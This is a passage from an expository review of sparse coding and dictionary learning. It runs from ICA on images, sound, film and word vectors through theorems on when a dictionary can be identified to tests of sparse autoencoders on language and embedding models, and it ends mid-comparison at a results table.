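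This is a serious problem for the idea that edges are the main higher-order structure in image patches, because the spherical model has no preferred directions and therefore no edges. It fits well because filter outputs tend to be large together in patches with strong contrast and small together in faint ones. The earlier example of two numbers with equal sizes and independent signs has the same kind of dependence. No rotation can remove it, but dividing each output by the overall strength of the patch can. Visual neurons do something similar, called divisive normalisation. In preliminary work, Eichhorn and colleagues found that normalisation combined with oriented filters gave an improvement of about 10%, and that normalisation alone was only 2% worse.

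ICA also did worse than PCA on rate-distortion, which measures the reconstruction error for a given number of bits when each coefficient is rounded. For the same error, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per coefficient than the better of the two versions of ICA. Most of this difference arises because ICA's directions are not perpendicular in pixel space. Rounding divides the space of patches into cells, and squared error is lowest when the cells are cubes, but ICA's cells are slanted. In a two-dimensional illustration with the same multi-information and the same number of bits, slanting the cells raised the error from 0.42 to 0.99. When Eichhorn and colleagues compared the whitened versions of PCA and ICA, which have the same geometry, the two performed almost equally. The test is therefore evidence against using edge filters to compress pixels, but only weak evidence about whether edges are the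 right features.

### The conflicting estimates

Lewicki and Olshausen reported a much larger gain in 1999, with learned functions 15 to 20% better than traditional ones. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the images in that study had already gone through a band-pass filter, which removes much of the second-order redundancy, so the same gain in bits is a larger share of what remains. If filtering had removed 2.5 of the 3.13 bits, for example, ICA's 0.077 bits would be 11% of the remainder instead of 2.4% of the total.

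Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported a gain of about 20% for greyscale images and over 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same photographs and could not reproduce either figure. They could not find the cause, because the earlier papers did not make clear how the entropies were estimated. Three things favour their low figure. Their estimators gave correct answers on artificial data, they published their code, and Weiss and Freeman found with a different kind of image model that whitening alone achieved 98% of the total performance.

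Researchers also disagree about how much higher-order redundancy images contain. Petrov and Zhaoping found little, but they looked only at neighbourhoods of about five pixels. Chandler and Field, who estimated entropy from the distances between similar patches, found more higher-order than second-order redundancy. Eichhorn and colleagues consider neither result conclusive. Estimates from distances are unreliable in high dimensions, and in both studies the second-order part changes if we rescale the brightness values, for instance by taking logarithms. So although ICA's low gain shows that linear edge filters remove little higher-order redundancy, images may still contain a lot of it.

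### Redundancy removed and structure found

Sparse coding found structure that looks meaningful while removing very little redundancy. This is possible because the number of bits removed does not measure how clear the resulting directions are. The extra 0.077 bits per pixel is a small gain, but it was enough to produce much the same kind of filter in experiments with different photographs, patch sizes and algorithms.

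A modality's total redundancy is therefore a poor guide to whether sparse dictionary learning will succeed. In photographs, more than 3 bits per pixel of the measured redundancy is second-order, meaning that it comes from correlations between pairs of pixels, and these correlations do not determine the edges that sparse coding finds. Sparse coding still finds edges in whitened photographs, which have lost these correlations, and the phase-randomised noise contains no edges even though it has the same correlations as the photographs.

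Bell and Sejnowski came close to testing the strong form of the hypothesis when they trained ICA on unwhitened patches as well as whitened ones. The two datasets differed by several bits of redundancy per pixel, but the results were qualitatively similar, although training on the unwhitened patches took much longer. This is not a full test, since the true features were unknown and ICA should in theory undo any reversible linear change to its input. Methods based on squared error cannot do this, so second-order redundancy can matter for them in practice. It can draw the dictionary towards high-variance directions, the problem Olshausen and Field's filter was meant to solve.

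### Describing causes

A defender of sparse coding can object that its aim is to recover what caused an image, not to save bits. Bell and Sejnowski try to recover the strengths of a patch's basis functions (the columns of the dictionary), which they call the underlying "causes" of the image. Loxley similarly describes efficient coding as an attempt to invert the process by which objects and light form an image. By this standard, a method could succeed while saving hardly any bits.

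The objection holds for compression, but it leads to a test that ICA fails. If ICA had recovered independent causes, shuffling each coefficient's values separately among the patches would not change the overall statistics. Eichhorn and colleagues did this and then converted the shuffled coefficients back to outputs of the random filters. The resulting outputs were nearly Gaussian, as sums of many independent quantities should be. The outputs from the real coefficients had a much sharper peak and heavier tails, so the coefficients are far from independent. Patches generated from the ICA model also looked no more like natural patches than those generated from random decorrelation.

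This is to be expected from how images form. One object's outline produces many edges at once, and a change in lighting strengthens or weakens all of them. Objects also hide one another, which a sum of basis functions cannot represent. The evidence does not support calling edges the true features, meaning the directions that generated the data, though they may still be useful and recognisable parts of an image.

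### Overcomplete codes

These measurements cover complete sets of linear filters, with as many filters as dimensions and a fixed formula for each output. Olshausen and Field's more general model allows noise and more functions than dimensions, and it finds the coefficients by a search. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) explains that when functions overlap, the sparsity cost selects only those needed for a given image, so the coefficients are no longer a linear function of the pixels. When one function represents an edge, others that overlap with it can stay inactive, whereas a fixed linear filter responds to the edge regardless of the other filters' outputs.

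An overcomplete code might therefore capture dependence that ICA misses. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski argue that the extra basis functions let the code approximate the data's distribution more closely. In 2009, Eichhorn and colleagues expected Olshausen and Field's model to match or beat the spherical model on log-loss, but nobody had yet compared the two.

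The evidence on coding efficiency is mixed. Lewicki and Olshausen's 1999 study found no rate-distortion advantage for overcomplete codes. But Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki's *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* found that an overcomplete set of learned wavelets (functions repeated at several positions and scales) coded images more efficiently than standard wavelets. The learned and standard wavelets differed in both shape and number, and the standard ones were not oriented.

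A code can also be very sparse without being compact. In *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images*, Perrinet (2016) used a fixed dictionary of edges at 24 orientations and 8 scales to describe 600 whitened photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. On average, 2,048 edges, or one for every 32 pixels, captured more than 95% of an image's energy. But the edges come from a set of about 16.7 million, so specifying each one can take up to 24 bits, not counting its strength. L0 leaves out these bits. Perrinet also found that sparseness varied considerably between photographs, from dense textures to images made up of a few distinct structures.

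## Did the classical method work on sound, moving images and words?

After the results on photographs, researchers applied ICA and sparse coding to recorded sound and film, and later to words. People could interpret the dictionaries learned from all three, although redundancy takes a different form in each.

### Sound

Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, trained ICA on short segments of environmental sounds (such as snapping twigs), animal calls, and speech. The environmental sounds gave brief filters, which were shorter at higher frequencies. The animal calls gave sine waves that filled the whole segment, much like a Fourier transform. Speech gave filters between these extremes, and so did a mixture of environmental sounds and animal calls.

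Sparsity explains the difference. The snap of a twig lasts a few thousandths of a second and contains many frequencies at once, so one brief function can describe most of it, while a code of long sine waves would need many. One sine wave describes a held note, but brief functions would have to repeat for as long as it lasts.

Lewicki compared the filters with measurements from the auditory nerve of cats. Each nerve fibre responds to a narrow band of frequencies, and the band is generally wider for fibres tuned to higher frequencies. The speech filters followed this pattern closely. The filters learned from the mixture did too, but that match is weaker evidence because Lewicki could choose the mixture's proportions. The speech was all American English, so Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Does the Auditory System Efficiently Code All Languages Or Just American English?*, repeated the analysis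 with 14 languages and found that the result held for them.

Within one modality, the dictionary can change a great deal with the statistics of the data. DeWeese and Zador (2006), in *Neurobiology*, give the example of a listener who may use only four words to describe musical instruments. For a rock band the best choice might be "guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard", while for an orchestra it might be "woodwind", "brass", "percussion" and "string". Redundancy also differs between sounds, because a held note is much easier to predict from its past than a crackle, yet ICA found orderly filters for both.

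Cutting sound into segments causes a problem of its own. A click can fall anywhere in a segment, so the dictionary needs many copies of the same brief function at different positions. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, avoided this with a convolutional code, in which each function can start at any moment:

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sᵢᵐ φₘ(t − τᵢᵐ) + ε(t)

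Here φₘ is a learned function, or kernel. Its i-th use starts at time τᵢᵐ with strength sᵢᵐ, and ε is the remaining error. To encode a sound, the algorithm finds the kernel and time that best match the signal, subtracts that kernel scaled by its strength, and repeats the search on the remainder until the next strength falls below a threshold. Learning then changes each kernel in the direction of the error left where the algorithm used it.

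Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise and trained them on sentences read aloud. The kernels became waves with a sharp start and a gradual decay, and some grew longer while others shrank. Twenty-five of them had a correlation above 0.8 with a measured response of a cat's nerve fibre, and the other five had one above 0.5. These correlations are high partly because Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar fibre for each kernel and aligned the two by hand. The relation between frequency and bandwidth across the whole set also matched, and it depends less on such choices. Their 2006 paper in *Nature*, *Efficient auditory coding*, reported similar agreement for kernels trained on a mixture of natural sounds.

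The code was also efficient at low bit rates. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, it reproduced speech with about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes, but above 60 kilobits per second it did worse than both. A few well-placed kernels capture the main events in speech with few bits, but capturing the faint remainder takes many more kernels. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the kernels' shapes from that of placing them freely in time, because the Fourier and wavelet codes lacked both.

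### Moving images

van Hateren and Ruderman (1998), in *Independent component analysis of natural image sequences*, gave ICA short blocks of film instead of single patches. The learned components were edges and bars that move. The matching filters, which compute how strongly each component is present, looked like moving stripes inside a stationary window. They covered a range of sizes, whereas earlier ICA on still photographs had produced only filters at the finest scale. Filters for coarse patterns generally preferred faster movement than filters for fine ones.

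A code that treats each frame separately fails to exploit much of the repetition in film. If an edge takes seven frames to cross a patch, the code needs seven active functions, even when one function fits the edge perfectly in each frame, and it does not record that all seven describe the same edge. A function that extends over the seven frames and includes the movement can represent the moving edge with a single strength.

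Olshausen (2003), in *Learning Sparse, Overcomplete Representations of Time-Varying Natural Images*, learned functions of this kind with a convolutional code like the one for sound. In one version, trained on a nature documentary, the dictionary had 200 functions, each 12 by 12 pixels and 7 frames long. The functions resembled the responses of V1 cells that prefer a particular direction of movement. The code represented the film as a series of brief events, each giving a function's start time and strength.

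Such a dictionary still has to store a separate function for every combination of shape and movement. Cadieu and Olshausen point out in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* that each unit is tied to one orientation, scale and place, so no unit represents motion on its own. If a cat and a ball both move left, they activate different functions. By the standard of cleanness, the dictionary lacks "moving left", even though its reconstruction may be excellent.

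### Learning from repetition

The algorithm can also use repetition in time to learn which patterns belong together. For example, two striped functions might be identical except that one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If a striped pattern drifts past them by a twelfth of a cycle per frame, the strength of the first function over four frames might be 2, 1.73, 1 and 0, and that of the second 0, 1, 1.73 and 2. Both strengths change in every frame, but the sum of their squares is always 4, which indicates that the pattern is present wherever its stripes are.

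Slow feature analysis searches for such quantities by finding functions of the input whose outputs y change as little as possible, as measured by the average of (dy/dt)². Each output must have zero mean and unit variance, which rules out constants, and the outputs must be uncorrelated, which stops them from all being the same. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, allowed every combination of the inputs and their pairwise products, so sums of squares were among the candidates. Each function received only two successive frames, so it couldn't become slow by averaging over a long period.

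The experimenters made a film from 36 still photographs by moving, turning and zooming a small window over each one to produce 250,000 frames. The learned functions whose outputs changed most slowly behaved like V1's complex cells, which respond to an edge of a given orientation but tolerate changes in its exact position. The window's movement created repetition between successive frames, which was enough for the algorithm to learn which views belong together. Shuffling the frames would have destroyed this signal, which an ordinary sparse code cannot use.

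In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen learned edges from repetition in natural film. They first removed correlations over time, which left higher-order redundancy between frames as the learning signal. They then looked for filters that tend to respond strongly, whether positively or negatively, when they responded strongly 40 milliseconds earlier. This criterion doesn't require sparsity, but it produced localised, oriented functions similar to those of sparse coding. The result weakens the inference from edges to sparse causes, since a different principle also produces edges.

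*Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) compared the two principles for groups of functions like the striped pair and found that they lead to substantially different features.

Cadieu and Olshausen combined both in a code that separates form from motion. It describes film with pairs of functions. Each pair has an amplitude, which measures how strongly a feature is present, and a phase, which gives the feature's position. In the striped example, the amplitude stays at 2 while the phase advances by 30 degrees per frame. Training penalises large amplitudes and changes in amplitude, but lets the phase change freely. After training on film of animals in grassland, the 400 pairs represented edges that can slide.

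A second layer then learned 100 patterns in how the phases change together. Some of its units shift the whole patch in one direction, others move only part of it, and others stretch or warp it. Each does so whatever the patch contains, so a single unit can now represent leftward movement. But Cadieu and Olshausen could not say what some units represented, and they suspected that others reflected movements too fast for the film's frame rate.

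### Words

Pixel values and sound pressures are quantities we can add and scale, and similar values mean similar things. Neither is true of the symbols that make up text. If we number the words in a vocabulary, word 17 is next to word 18 for no reason related to meaning. The usual alternative gives each word its own axis, with a 1 on that axis and 0 on all the others. Every pair of words is then equally far apart, and sparse dictionary learning has a perfect but useless solution with one direction per word, an L0 of 1 and no error.

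Word vectors had to come first. Programs such as word2vec place words in a space of a few hundred dimensions so that words with similar neighbours in text are close together. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that one version of word2vec approximately encodes the following quantity for each pair of words, apart from a constant:

PMI(w, w′) = log₂ [P(w, w′) / (P(w) P(w′))]

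This pointwise mutual information is 3 bits if two words occur together eight times as often as expected by chance. Its average over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the multi-information between two nearby words. If nearby words were independent, every value would be zero and the vectors would have nothing to encode. For words, then, the method needs some redundancy between tokens, because that redundancy creates the space in which the dictionary is learned.

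Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, learned sparse word vectors directly from counts of which words occur together. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to existing word vectors. To test these sparse vectors, they showed people five words that scored high on one dimension and one word that did not belong. People found the odd word 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 17% expected by guessing.

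Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked whether a word's senses can be recovered from its single vector. They first tested whether that vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. They replaced two unrelated words with one invented word throughout the text and retrained the vectors. The invented word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. The rarer word's weight fell only slowly as that word became rarer, so an uncommon sense can still contribute noticeably to the vector.

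To separate a word's senses, Arora and colleagues learned one dictionary for the whole vocabulary. It had about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and each word could use at most five. The directions, which they called "discourse atoms", corresponded to topics. For "tie", the selected directions were close to words about clothing, sports results, electrical wiring and opera. When they repeated the training from another random start, a large share of the directions reappeared. They discarded about 100 that seemed meaningless.

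To compare the algorithm with people, they took 200 ambiguous words and mixed each word's true senses with false ones to make 20 candidates. The algorithm picked out the true senses about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers, but native speakers did better. This is good evidence that many directions match senses people recognise. It is weaker evidence that the directions cover all of a word's senses, because the limit of five applies however many senses a word has, and a sense too rare to affect the vector can't be recovered from it.

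### Sums of sparse causes

In each of these cases, a few causes out of many possible ones add up to the data. This is almost literally true of sound, because waves from separate sources add in the air. It is approximately true of word vectors, as the invented words showed. It is less true of film, because objects hide one another, but most small patches contain only a few edges at a time.

The level of redundancy seems to matter less. It varies widely between kinds of sound, film has repetition between frames that photographs lack, and a list of word vectors has no natural order. The method gave interpretable results in every case, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the hypothesis.

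However, this comparison provides only limited evidence. Nobody designed these experiments to vary redundancy, and we have to infer its level from other data. All the cases are also successes. Without failures for comparison, we can't tell whether sparse causes made the method work or are merely present in most natural data. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish a dictionary that made no sense.

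The standard for success also differed by modality. Results for sound were judged by their similarity to a cat's auditory nerve, results for film by their similarity to cells in V1, and results for words by their agreement with human readers. None of these standards measures whether the method recovered known true features, and they can conflict. Waves that extend across the whole input were considered a failure to find local structure when PCA produced them from photographs, but the right answer when ICA produced them from animal calls.

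The dictionary also depends on settings unrelated to the data. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland trained dictionaries of different sizes on patches from the same 50 photographs, so the redundancy of the data did not change. With 100 functions, roughly one per dimension left after filtering, they obtained the familiar edges. With about ten times as many functions and only 1% of them active at once, the dictionary split into long ridges, round spots and gratings.

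## When can the true dictionary be recovered at all?

Suppose some data come from a fixed dictionary, with a few features active at a time. We can recover this dictionary only if no other dictionary explains the data equally well. We ignore differences in the order of the directions and in their scale, since we can always list them in another order, or double a direction's length and halve its strengths, and still explain the data equally well. If the data determine everything else, the dictionary is identifiable.

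### What recovery requires

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that a dictionary is identifiable under conditions on its directions, on which features occur together, and on the number of samples. Each code must also be sparse, with at most k of the m features active. If a point could use as many directions as the space has dimensions, almost any set of directions could describe every point, so the data could not identify the true dictionary.

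The directions must not be too alike. Their coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. For the earlier directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the coherence is 0.8, which is the similarity between d₂ and d₃. Replacing d₂ with d₃ moves a point by only 0.63, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions, so a little noise can hide which of the two was active.

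Coherence compares only pairs, which is not always enough. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have a coherence of just 0.5, but they add up to zero. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 therefore give the same point as strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The restricted isometry property (RIP) tests larger groups. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with up to a chosen number of non-zero entries. If δ is below 1, no such code except zero gives Dz = 0. The three directions satisfy this with δ = 0.5 for two non-zero entries, but for three the code (1, 1, 1) gives zero, so δ cannot be below 1. To tell apart all codes with k active features, we need the property for 2k entries, because the difference between two such codes can have that many.

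Nobody can check the RIP exhaustively for an SAE, since a dictionary of 4,096 directions contains more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore requires it only for combinations of features that occur in the data. The paper proves that if reconstruction is also accurate and the codes are varied enough, two training runs must find nearly the same dictionary and codes.

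Features must also occur in enough different combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar require that the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common. For example, suppose nine features are arranged in a 3 by 3 grid, and each data point activates one whole row or one whole column. No feature is ever active alone, but each is the only feature that its row and column share. These six combinations, out of 84 possible groups of three, therefore meet the requirement.

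Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires that the strengths vary within each combination and that each combination has enough samples. For the grid, it guarantees recovery from 1,014 samples, 169 for each row or column. For the same design with 64 features, eight active at a time, the guarantee requires about 500 billion samples. Far fewer would probably be enough, because in their simulations of small cases a small fraction of the guaranteed number nearly always was. They have not shown that their other conditions are necessary either.

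The guarantee holds under moderate noise, though errors in the learned directions grow in proportion to the noise. It also partly holds if we guess the dictionary's size wrong. If we learn 11 directions for the nine features in the grid, at least seven of the true features will be among them, given enough samples.

### Redundancy is not a requirement

None of these conditions mentions how redundant the data are, and two examples show that redundancy is neither sufficient nor necessary for recovery.

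Take two Gaussian pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, which share 1.68 bits. They could have come from two independent Gaussian causes s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1:

x₁ = s₁, x₂ = 0.95s₁ + 0.312s₂

They could equally have come from two other independent causes, t₁ and t₂:

x₁ = 0.987t₁ + 0.158t₂, x₂ = 0.987t₁ − 0.158t₂

The two dictionaries contain different directions, but both give x₁ and x₂ a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two dictionaries produce the same data distribution, and we cannot tell which is right however many samples we have.

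The same problem affects overcomplete dictionaries and the sparse objective itself. Let y be Gaussian data after whitening, and let R be any rotation. Rotating every direction of a dictionary D changes the loss for one data point to

‖y − RDz‖² + λ · S(z) = ‖Rᵀy − Dz‖² + λ · S(z)

Rotating whitened Gaussian data leaves its distribution unchanged, so Rᵀy has the same distribution as y. The average loss is therefore the same for RD as for D for any rotation R, and training does not favour either dictionary. Raising the original correlation to 0.999999 increases the redundancy to about 9.5 bits but does not change the distribution of the whitened data. Without whitening, squared error favours some directions over others according to their variance.

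The earlier rotation example had two independent sparse causes, which share no bits. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u and v, which share 0.68 bits. In 18% of cases exactly one cause is active, and the points (u, v) then lie on two diagonal lines, which are the true directions. A sparse code finds these directions because each point on the lines needs only one active feature. It would find them just as well if we observed the causes without rotating them.

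So we can't recover the causes of the Gaussian pixels at 1.68 bits or at 9.5, but we can recover the sparse causes at 0.68 bits or at zero. Recovery depends on whether the data contain sparse structure that a rotation would destroy.

### Features that always occur together

Some dependence between features prevents recovery. Suppose two true features with directions a and b are always active together, with equal strengths. They then contribute only multiples of a + b to the data, so no method can separate them, however many samples it has.

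If their strengths vary separately, the data reveal the plane that contains a and b, but counting active features still doesn't determine the directions within it. For any strengths z₁ and z₂,

z₁a + z₂b = z₁(a − ½b) + (z₂ + ½z₁)b

Both sides use two features, and their strengths are non-negative whenever z₁ and z₂ are. To choose between them, we would need more information, such as the distribution of the strengths, which ICA can sometimes use.

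This dependence can be tiny, measured in bits. If both features are on for 2% of inputs, their on-off states share only 0.14 bits, far less than the two correlated pixels. If they are on for one input in a million, they share about 0.00002 bits and are just as inseparable. We therefore can't determine whether recovery is possible from the total number of bits, and have to know which variables depend on each other and how.

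### A theory of atomic features

These results assume that true features exist. In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, this assumption becomes a postulate with testable consequences. A language model turns an input into a vector

f(x) = Az(x)

where A holds M "atomic" directions of length one and z(x) holds their non-negative strengths, of which at most K are non-zero. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the RIP for codes with up to 2K active features, so f(x) determines z(x).

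Their uniqueness theorem also requires the inputs to be K-rich, meaning that they use every possible set of K features, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces could contain them. Under this condition, no exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K active features. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some input. An exact dictionary with the same M and K must be the atomic one, apart from the order of its directions.

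K-richness is a demanding condition. If "Labrador" never occurs without "dog", some of the required combinations are missing and the theorem no longer applies. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can hold with far fewer combinations, as the grid shows, but it fixes the number of active features in advance and limits the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues instead compare dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities.

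An actual SAE probably has fewer features than the model has atoms, and it reconstructs its input imperfectly. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m directions recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The dictionary must allow K active features, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. Also, whenever one atom is active, any other must have at least some fixed probability of being off. This excludes atoms that always occur together.

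As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more of the most common atoms. The researchers illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. If that person had a very small vocabulary, the word "sidewalktree" would be efficient. But they would then need a second word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so a larger vocabulary does better with "tree" and "sidewalk".

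The guarantee is numerically weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only as √m, so a 32-fold increase from 4,096 to 131,072 directions raises it less than sixfold. If frequencies fall as 1/i or more slowly, the theorem does not guarantee a growing set, although Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

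Another theorem covers hierarchies in which a child feature such as "Labrador" is active only when its parent "dog" is. Each family has one parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has separate features that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. Their directions may differ from the true ones, because we can move part of the parent's direction into the child's, as with a and b above, without changing when either is active.

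### Tests on text embeddings

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, with k rising from 32 to 128.

If larger dictionaries keep the common atoms, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. The researchers counted a feature as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in each larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of features in the 4,096-feature SAEs were persistent. The researchers also retrained some Gemini SAEs from a different random start, which shows how many features reappear when the size stays the same.

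| SAE size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Reappear at the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

At 32,768 features, the share of features that persist in Gemini is close to the share that reappear after retraining at the same size, so most of the loss may come from the random start rather than the change in size. The rows are not directly comparable because a feature from the smallest SAE needs a match in eight larger ones, while a feature from the SAE with 32,768 features needs only two. In the SAEs with at least 16,384 features, more common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

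SAEs trained on different texts should likewise share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five mixtures of their datasets, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in another mixture's SAE, against at most 15% for PCA. PCA is a weak baseline here, because its directions depend on variance and a change in the mixture can easily rotate them. Some of the mixtures also share datasets, which raises the match rates of both methods.

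To test the hierarchy prediction, the researchers used labels with known hierarchies, such as the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. On average, single features matched the labels best in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features, at every level of each hierarchy. Some parent features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, the feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features, this fell to 24% because another feature had combined "a" with "ab". At 131,072, it was back to 95%. The dip vanished when the smaller SAEs also used k = 128 active features, so the limit on active features may have caused it more than dictionary size did.

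Together these results are good evidence that SAEs of different sizes find many of the same directions. They are weaker evidence that the directions are atoms, because nobody knows the true features of either model and a merged feature can also be stable. But a merged feature should tend to split as the dictionary grows, so finding the same directions after a 32-fold increase in size supports the theory.

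The tests cannot show whether redundancy between tokens matters. Each text produced only one vector, so the SAEs never received a sequence of similar vectors from neighbouring tokens. A question and its answer did produce separate, related vectors, but two related vectors are very different from thousands of nearly identical patches in a film. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other representations next, including language model activations.

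### What the training objective prefers

Even if the data determine a true dictionary, a different one may score better on the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy, without assuming that true features exist. At an optimum, no feature can be active only when another particular feature is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" feature that fires on every dog and a "Labrador" feature that fires only on Labradors. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem on hierarchies.

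The difference comes from how the two objectives penalise active features. As in the earlier example of the blue square, the L1 penalty is lower for one merged direction than for two separate ones, so it favours a single Labrador feature, with "dog" off for Labradors. Peng and colleagues allow up to K active features without penalty, so "dog" and "Labrador" can both be active as long as the limit leaves room.

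Dorrell's conditions also allow strong dependence between features. Two highly correlated features can still form a stable pair if they switch on and off together while their strengths vary enough. Independent sparse features are stable too. Instability arises when one feature's range of values shrinks while the other is off, as happens to "Labrador" when "dog" is off, so the amount of correlation alone does not determine whether a pair is stable.

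To check the theory, Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of features from an SAE trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2. No pair violated the conditions on the kind of web text used in training, but some did when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. A dictionary can therefore be optimal for one kind of data and unsuitable for another, even when both are text and the network is the same.

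With unlimited features, one optimal solution to the L1 objective gives every data point its own direction, so a larger dictionary is not always better under L1. This is consistent with the recovery principle, which concerns dictionaries smaller than the true one.

An SAE can reach nearly zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows this for features so rare that they almost always occur alone. Training can also get stuck. In one example with two true features, one learned feature responds to both while the other never activates, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. By contrast, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's unique optimum recovers all true features when they are extremely sparse,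 but that an SAE may fail to do so in general. The two papers analyse different versions of the problem, so extreme sparsity alone does not guarantee recovery for every SAE.

### Conditions that may differ by modality

Several of the conditions may vary between modalities. An image patch that contains parts of several objects may need more active features than a piece of a word, and more active features make the code harder to recover even when the dictionary is known. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features, whereas the number a sparse solver needs grows only slightly faster than linearly. An SAE's simple encoder may therefore fail where a solver would succeed.

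Modalities may differ too in how many different combinations their features form. The harmonics of a musical note usually sound together, and a face usually contains both eyes and a mouth. Set phrases can likewise make features occur together in text. Modalities may also differ in how much of their content comes from rare features, which would change T(m) and therefore the number of features that a dictionary of a given size can recover. The similarity between feature directions depends partly on the network, which can give the same two features similar directions or very different ones.

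Redundancy between tokens can matter indirectly, through variety and sample size. A million patches from a static film may contain fewer combinations of features than a million patches from unrelated photographs. Collecting more varied film would remove this problem without changing how predictable each frame is from the one before.

In a rare matched comparison of text and images, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. With TopK, the image SAEs had a higher squared error (0.217, against 0.166 for text, on activations scaled to length one) but were slightly more stable across random starts. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.84 for images and 0.81 for text, and the overlap between the sets of active features was 52% for images and 40% for text.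 When negative strengths were also allowed, text became more stable, with a similarity of 0.87 against 0.86 for images and an overlap of 63% against 52%. This is limited evidence because it covers only one network per modality, but changing the SAE was enough to reverse the stability ranking on the same data.

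## What goes wrong when the right answer is known?

Researchers can change one property of artificial data at a time and measure how recovery changes. Comparing real images with real text can't provide this causal evidence, because the two differ in many properties at once.

### Independent features in a crowded space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them. Features switched on independently of one another, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of data points. In the other, frequencies ranged from 6.3% down to about one in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features seen in practice.

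The SAEs had ideal settings, with 3,200 learned features and a target L0 of 20. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was at least 0.8. The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs order their features and train the first few hundred, the first few thousand and so on, so that each group can reconstruct the input without the later features.

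| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7 to 9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7 to 9% |
| Matryoshka | 1 of 3,200 | 7 to 9% |

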